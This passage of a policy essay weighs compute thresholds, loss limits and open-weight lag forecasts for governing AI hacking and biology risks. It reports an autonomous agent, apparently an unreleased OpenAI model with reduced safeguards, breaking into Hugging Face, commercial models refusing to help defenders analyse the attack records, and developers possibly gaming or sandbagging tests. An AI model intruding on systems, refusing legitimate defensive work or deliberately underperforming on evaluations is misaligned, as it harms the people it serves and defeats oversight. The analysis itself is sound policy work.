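Even the EU's broad count captures little of the compute behind a distilled model. If a large model needs about a trillion operations to write one token, the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude took 10^23 FLOP to produce, or 1% of the EU threshold. Most of the compute went into training Claude, and Recital 111 doesn't clearly count compute used to train a rival's model. A clause like the one in New York's 2025 bill would help only if the copied model was itself above the threshold.

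Training-compute thresholds also exclude the compute used to run a model, even though the same model can do more when it reasons for longer or works on a task for hours as an agent.

In AISI's tests, each attempt on a simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. At a trillion operations per token, that is 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's training-compute threshold. An attacker could run a thousand attempts, and none of that compute would count toward a training threshold.

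### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to fast algorithmic progress.

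The total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so counting the later training stages wouldn't bring these models over the American thresholds. One commenter there thinks the statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If so, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses most of the others it sells.

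The disclosure also gives reason to doubt outside estimates. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation Claude models took, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If they made the same mistake about other closed developers, Grok 4's advantage in computation over Kimi K2.5 was smaller than 86-fold, and the forecasts of 30 models above 10^26 by January may be too high. It would then be less urgent to deal with too many models crossing the threshold and more urgent to catch capable models that fall below it.

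McCandlish says that because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The company expects the change to affect it more than it affects most rivals, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

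A 10^25 threshold would be a clear improvement for closed American models, but it would miss all eight open-weight models in Epoch AI's table, each of which used less than 6 × 10^24. Covering them would require a threshold of about 4 × 10^24 or lower, and by the sixfold estimate it would need to be lowered again within months.

backslashN worries about a larger consequence. Some proposals for international agreements would have countries monitor all the big computing clusters, on the theory that nobody could build a dangerous model elsewhere. The less computation such a model needs, the more clusters they would have to watch. The commenter replies that the most dangerous abilities may still require 10^26 FLOP or more. Until the developers of Mythos-class models publish their totals, outsiders can't tell.

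### Limits tied to pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that laboratories should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures the result of pretraining instead of the compute it used. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 0.7 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

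A loss limit, unlike a compute threshold, doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. A company that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation still reaches the limit.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects new transformative abilities when models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's data, but admits he doesn't know what they will be. He published OpenAI's figures to start the comparison.

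Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed those figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Radar Digital reports that benchmark scores didn't speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

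Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
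|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was far more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents involving its models.

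Average loss per token is also hard to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71, and the second looks much closer to any limit. Laboratories could avoid this by reporting loss per character on a shared set of texts, but they would have to agree on the texts and keep them out of the training data.

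Mowshowitz (2026), who supports publishing loss figures, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training. A proposed limit based on loss therefore has a serious defect, because a company could have gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 without coming noticeably closer to it.

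Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and he would give independent evaluators access to the laboratories. These measures describe what people are worried about much better, but using them gives up the main advantage of a compute threshold, since someone has to train and test the model before knowing whether the rule applies.

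Both proposals are meant to slow the leading laboratories, and neither depends on open-weight developers taking part. If only the leaders stopped at a limit, open-weight models would probably reach the same level within months.

Pretraining loss would also be a poor way to track those followers. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same pretraining loss because they share a base model, but GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking.

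## What would rules built on the lag require, and can the time be used?

Compute thresholds and loss limits apply to whoever trains a particular model, so neither helps a hospital or a browser maker predict when attackers will be able to download an equivalent. A rule built on the lag would be based on that date. It would assume the capability will spread and use the months before then to prepare.

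### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, named those months the "adaptation buffer". She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner shares their worry about attacks but thinks such restrictions can't work indefinitely, because any given ability gets cheaper every year. A government can follow the world's most advanced systems by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to watch everyone who can afford a model good enough to help, and that group keeps growing. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would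 start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to accept the spread and prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. During that time, a government could train the operators of power grids and water systems, pay for security tools built on the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she isn't a security expert. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner, and modest restrictions, such as keeping the newest models closed for a while, lengthen it by delaying its end.

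*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described in general terms what preparing involves. It argues that AI policy should include measures that reduce the harm from an ability without changing who has it, just as climate policy includes building sea walls as well as cutting emissions. It sorts these measures by when they act. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, make it less likely to succeed by training people and limiting who may open sensitive files, and make the theft less damaging by keeping some false documents on its servers.

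AISI's "preparation time" is the same idea with a number attached, the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in hacking.

### A procedure in five steps

None of these authors wrote a rule, but their ideas fit together into one.

| Step | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a dangerous ability in the best closed models | AISI and CAISI test hacking ability with developers' cooperation | A way to compel American developers to take part |
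| Estimate when downloadable models will have it, as a range | AISI and Epoch AI publish lags for hacking | Any lag for biology |
| Set dates by which defenders must act | Security agencies give general advice | The dates, and someone with the power to set them |
| Give defenders early access | Anthropic's partner programme and Z.ai's two weeks with security firms | Access for small and poorly funded defenders |
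| Test each strong open-weight model and revise the dates | AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within weeks | Any date to revise |

The third step is the biggest gap. When AISI published its lag figure in July, it pointed readers to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get the basics right and use AI for defence, but that advice has no deadline. A rule might set a date by which hospitals must replace software that no longer gets security updates, and the regulators who already oversee hospitals, banks and power companies could enforce it.

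Such a rule would put the burden on the people at risk instead of the companies that created the risk, so somebody has to pay for it. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to set money aside. They also give several reasons why societies adapt slowly even when some people understand the danger, including weak institutions and poor communication between sectors. They cite smoking, where societies took decades to act on known harms.

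A regulator would also need to know which organisations could meet a deadline. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) outlines a way to measure this: choose a shock to prepare for, then assess the money, skills and political support available to deal with it. The framework remains a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

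Early access goes mostly to defenders who are already strong. The White House has started to address this with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced on 14 July 2026. It checks and ranks flaws found with AI, then sends them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. The announcement included no figures on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. Even well-funded organisations can be slow. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, companies with strong reasons to adopt such tools often do so more slowly than attackers, which leaves flaws open for long periods.

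### Testing the forecast on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

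If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November. These are the strongest open-weight models released in that period.

| Model | Weights public | Time since 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 days | Reached step 11 of the network, against 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 111 days | Reached step 17, and finished once in ten attempts |
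| GLM-5.3 | Late August | Under five months | 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 165 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 days | About level with Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model |

The forecast was right, with three days to spare. By late August, GLM-5.3 was close enough that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, counted it as the model that crossed the line, though it fell slightly short on Epoch AI's index. Either answer falls within the window, but AISI had cautioned that its lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

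One success is weak evidence, and the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro is indirect because AISI used newer networks and a different Anthropic model. The window also covers only some hacking skills. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal that put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws in a targeted search. If so, a model with that ability could be downloaded 52 days before the window opened. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but still trailed them at writing exploits. A rule would need separate dates for finding flaws and for exploiting them.

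This forecast wasn't possible in April, because AISI didn't publish the range of four to seven months until July. Its earlier range was six to ten months, which gives a window from 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro also falls inside that window, so the older lag would also have looked right, but GLM-5.3 falls well before it.

The difference matters to anyone working to a deadline. Suppose a software company had planned in April to finish its security work by 7 October, the earliest date under the old lag. In the second half of July it would have learned that the earliest date was now 7 August, two or three weeks away. Revising the estimate was correct, but the company would have lost two months to prepare.

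A regulator could soften this by setting dates from the shortest measured lag and treating partial successes as warnings. Kimi K3 finished the network once in July, which was a sign to hurry. Finishing too early mainly means spending money sooner than necessary, which is much less harmful than finishing after the attackers.

### Firefox and PHP

Time to fix a flaw is useful only if the fix reaches people before an attack does. Developers often publish a security fix in their source code before the update arrives on users' machines, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Security people call this interval the patch gap, and exploiting it used to take scarce expertise.

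In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a downloadable model could turn security fixes into working attacks. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users, in a sandbox with no internet connection. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and with no human help. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of a user who visited a web page the model had built. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome, though Epoch AI thinks better prompting or a stronger model might change that. Phones and routers also have a gap between when a fix is written and when it reaches users.

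Mythos Preview could already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built eight attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The attacks let it run its own code on the target, which is more serious than stealing files. The tests differ too much to measure a lag, but they do show that an ability found in a restricted model reached a freely downloadable one within the year.

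Finding and fixing flaws faster gives attackers more published fixes to study, so a software maker that spends the whole buffer looking for flaws could leave the users who are slowest to update worse off. Defenders also need to use some of the buffer to shorten the patch gap, by shipping updates sooner after a fix becomes public and installing them automatically. Neither step helps router owners who never update.

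Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested this in October 2026. Researchers had reported them after audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

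People with access to the best closed models found the flaws in PHP because they went looking for them. The fixes came two weeks before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. This is a very direct example of defenders using the lag, though the margin was uncomfortably small.

Serious flaws in GitLab, a service for storing code, and a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance came in the same weeks, and people started to talk about a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He had based this on GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He had expected security incidents to increase faster, but no sudden collapse.

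Lambert still mostly stands by this, but says he is nervous about it and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also points out that an exploit is one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. He doesn't think cryptocurrency thefts are a good measure, because that industry has a long history of them.

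October's events don't settle his question. Closed models found the PHP flaws, so the emergency would probably have happened without open-weight models. A better test would compare the number of successful attacks on organisations that had updated their software with the number on those that hadn't, before and after a strong open-weight release. If most victims hadn't updated, the buffer is working for people who use it.

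### Biology needs an earlier start

A software maker can ship an emergency fix in days, but nobody can protect a population exposed to a new disease that quickly. The measures Toner lists for biology include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. A government could pass a rule on DNA orders fairly quickly. New vaccines and the factories to make them usually take years, so four to seven months would be far too short for most of these measures.

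Rules could start the clock when a capability is forecast instead of when a test detects it. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anyone who began building defences then has had over a year. Bernardi and colleagues cite a similar case in hacking, where two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get good at finding flaws.

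Acting on a forecast risks spending money on a danger that doesn't arrive. For biology that risk is fairly easy to accept, since disease monitoring and flexible vaccine factories would also help against natural epidemics. Legacy hospital computers are a harder case because replacing them can also take years, and the published lags for hacking are shorter than that.

Delay is also more valuable when defences take longer to build. Keeping a model closed for an extra six months does little for a vendor that needs two weeks to patch a flaw, but it could matter a great deal to a country building vaccine capacity. That supports restricting models with dangerous biological skills more strictly than models that are good at hacking, as long as the restrictions hold back the people who would misuse them.

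### Whom does withholding delay?

The buffer works only if defenders get the capability before attackers do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when that happens. A state spy agency can steal a model, train on its outputs or buy access through a middleman, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software usually can't. If a company withholds a model, the volunteer may wait longer than the spies.

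In the model, a company chooses among four policies. It can keep its AI system closed, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Three groups react: capable attackers, casual attackers who will use only what is easy to get, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

| Variable | What it measures | A higher value favours |
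|---|---|---|
| Attackers' substitution rate (λ_S) | How fast capable attackers find an equivalent elsewhere | Publishing the weights |
| Defenders' substitution rate (λ_D) | How fast ordinary defenders find one | Keeping the model closed |
| Deployment rate (μ) | How fast selected defenders turn access into working protection | A head start for defenders |
| Defensive reach and productivity (n, η) | How much protection a wide range of users adds | Publishing the weights |
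| Casual misuse (m) | Harm by people who had no other way to get the model | Keeping the model closed |
| Irreversible loss (I) | Lasting harm because nobody can recall the copies | Keeping the model closed |

A group with substitution rate λ takes an average of 1/λ years to find an equivalent. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give averages of about 1.05 and 1.43 years, so attackers find one about four and a half months sooner on average. Whenever the attackers' rate, λ_S, is higher than the defenders' rate, λ_D, restriction gives capable attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders.

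The chance that a group has an equivalent after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). After one year, that chance is 61% for the capable attackers, 50% for the defenders and close to zero for casual attackers. Publishing the weights on day one would have raised all of these to 100%, adding 39 points for the capable attackers, 50 for the defenders and nearly 100 for the casual attackers. The case for openness is that defenders gain more than capable attackers, and the case against it is that casual attackers gain the most.

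The fact that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders doesn't by itself justify releasing a model. Keeping it closed is still better if casual misuse is severe, the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence, or publishing would cause a large permanent loss. It also works well when capable attackers are slow to find substitutes or defenders already have them. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, and publishing adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

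Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, keeping the AI model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Keeping the AI model closed was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

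For a rule built on the lag, the most useful part is the formula for a head start of length τ. It gives the probability that a defender has protection in place before capable attackers find an equivalent and before the model becomes public:

probability = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The lag can stand in for τ, since an open-weight equivalent ends the head start much as publication would. With Commey's value for attackers, these are the chances for a defender who needs about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and for one who needs two years (μ = 0.5).

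| Head start | Defender who needs about five months | Defender who needs two years |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (GLM-5.3's security partners) | 9% | 2% |
| Two months (a strong model's lag in general ability) | 32% | 7% |
| Four months | 50% | 13% |
| Seven months | 63% | 20% |
| Ten months | 68% | 24% |

A fast defender with four months does twice as well as a slow one with ten. Helping slow organisations move faster therefore does more than lengthening the lag, at least with these values. Even an unlimited head start gives the fast defender only 72%, because a capable attacker may find another route first.

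Commey chose the values for illustration. Nobody has measured them, and a published lag doesn't supply them. AISI's lag of four to seven months is the time between a closed release and a comparable open-weight one. But a spy agency may get the capability sooner through theft, and a small hospital may get it later or never, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Dates based on the lag would protect best against the many ordinary criminals who wait for a model they can download and run on a rented server.

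Restriction can get in a defender's way. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The company wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. Staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case doesn't show how often refusals harm defenders. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model on hand for emergencies.

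Moonshot makes a related argument for its own releases, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. It says open weights let more organisations check their software, including older systems that get little attention. Those organisations benefit only if they have the staff and hardware to run the checks.

### Who answers for a trend?

A regulator can fine a company that releases a dangerous model, but a rule built only on the lag tracks a trend and could leave victims without anyone to hold responsible. Setting deadlines for defenders would even shift some of the blame onto a hospital that missed one.

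Regulating developers as companies, whatever models they make, would restore some of that responsibility. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. It compares developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a mistake at any time can make a safe product dangerous. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because medicines change little after they go on sale.

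Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators would need to update a spending threshold much less often than one based on training compute. A law that applied only once a model showed dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason not to look for them, and a spending threshold avoids this. Rules for companies can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, a disloyal employee, or a hundred small models working together.

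Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do. A rule built on the lag would most obviously require them to tell the government as soon as an internal model shows a dangerous ability and to give defenders early access to that model. Telling the government before release would have added about 114 days of warning for Fable 5, by Cloutier and colleagues' estimate.

Entity-based rules would mostly miss the companies that end the buffer by catching up. Z.ai and MiniMax spend so much less than Anthropic that a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups might also exempt them, and they are in China anyway. The rules can improve the early warning and hold the leaders responsible for their own security, but they do little to stop the followers.

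Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is weighing a self-regulatory organisation for AI, similar to those that police American securities firms. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government agency and then to the courts. Critics expect the industry to capture it or its rules to stifle the industry. Such a body could also publish lags and set dates, but only if its founders gave it that job.

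### Sudden jumps

An average lag describes typical progress, and the capabilities people worry about most tend to arrive suddenly, as Mythos Preview's did in April.

Mythos Preview also shows how to limit the damage. Epoch AI judged it about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits. If open-weight models had stayed on their own trend, four to seven months behind the old closed-model trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in November 2026. Open-weight developers copied the jump, so counting from the day the ability first appeared worked much better than extending a trend line. The zero-lag forecast for 3 December failed for a similar reason, because it extended a line through a one-time drop.

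Toner worries that somebody could find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. This kind of jump would be harder to handle because no new closed model would start the clock. Z.ai did something milder when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training. Regularly retesting older open-weight models with the latest methods would catch some of these improvements, but only after someone had found the technique.

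### Gaming the number

Once a published lag has consequences, companies will try to influence it. An open-weight developer could tune its model to the official tests to look closer to the frontier, which would bring deadlines forward unnecessarily. A developer worried about export controls could deliberately lower its model's hacking scores. A closed developer might prefer a short lag, because its safety framework may allow weaker safeguards once rivals have caught up. Private tests that change regularly make this harder, but outsiders can't check the results.

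Attackers could also use a published lag to estimate when to expect a better tool. They would learn little from it, since developers announce their models' hacking skills themselves, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A lag for hacking in general, given as a range of several months, seems safe to publish. But details of which systems the new models can break into should go first to the people who run those systems.

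### When the lag is close to zero

Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days in general ability when its weights came out, and a leading open-weight developer could one day reach a dangerous ability first. A deadline based on the lag would then be useless because it would already have passed, and defenders would have only the time the developer chose to give them. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. By the formula above, a fast defender would have a 9% chance with that much time.

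If the lag is short, defenders would get most of their time from forecasts, as they already do in biology. They would have to prepare for abilities that no public model has yet, using trials inside the leading companies and trends in earlier models. Toner admits that this might fail. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive at once, and she doesn't claim that buffers help against AI systems that escape human control.
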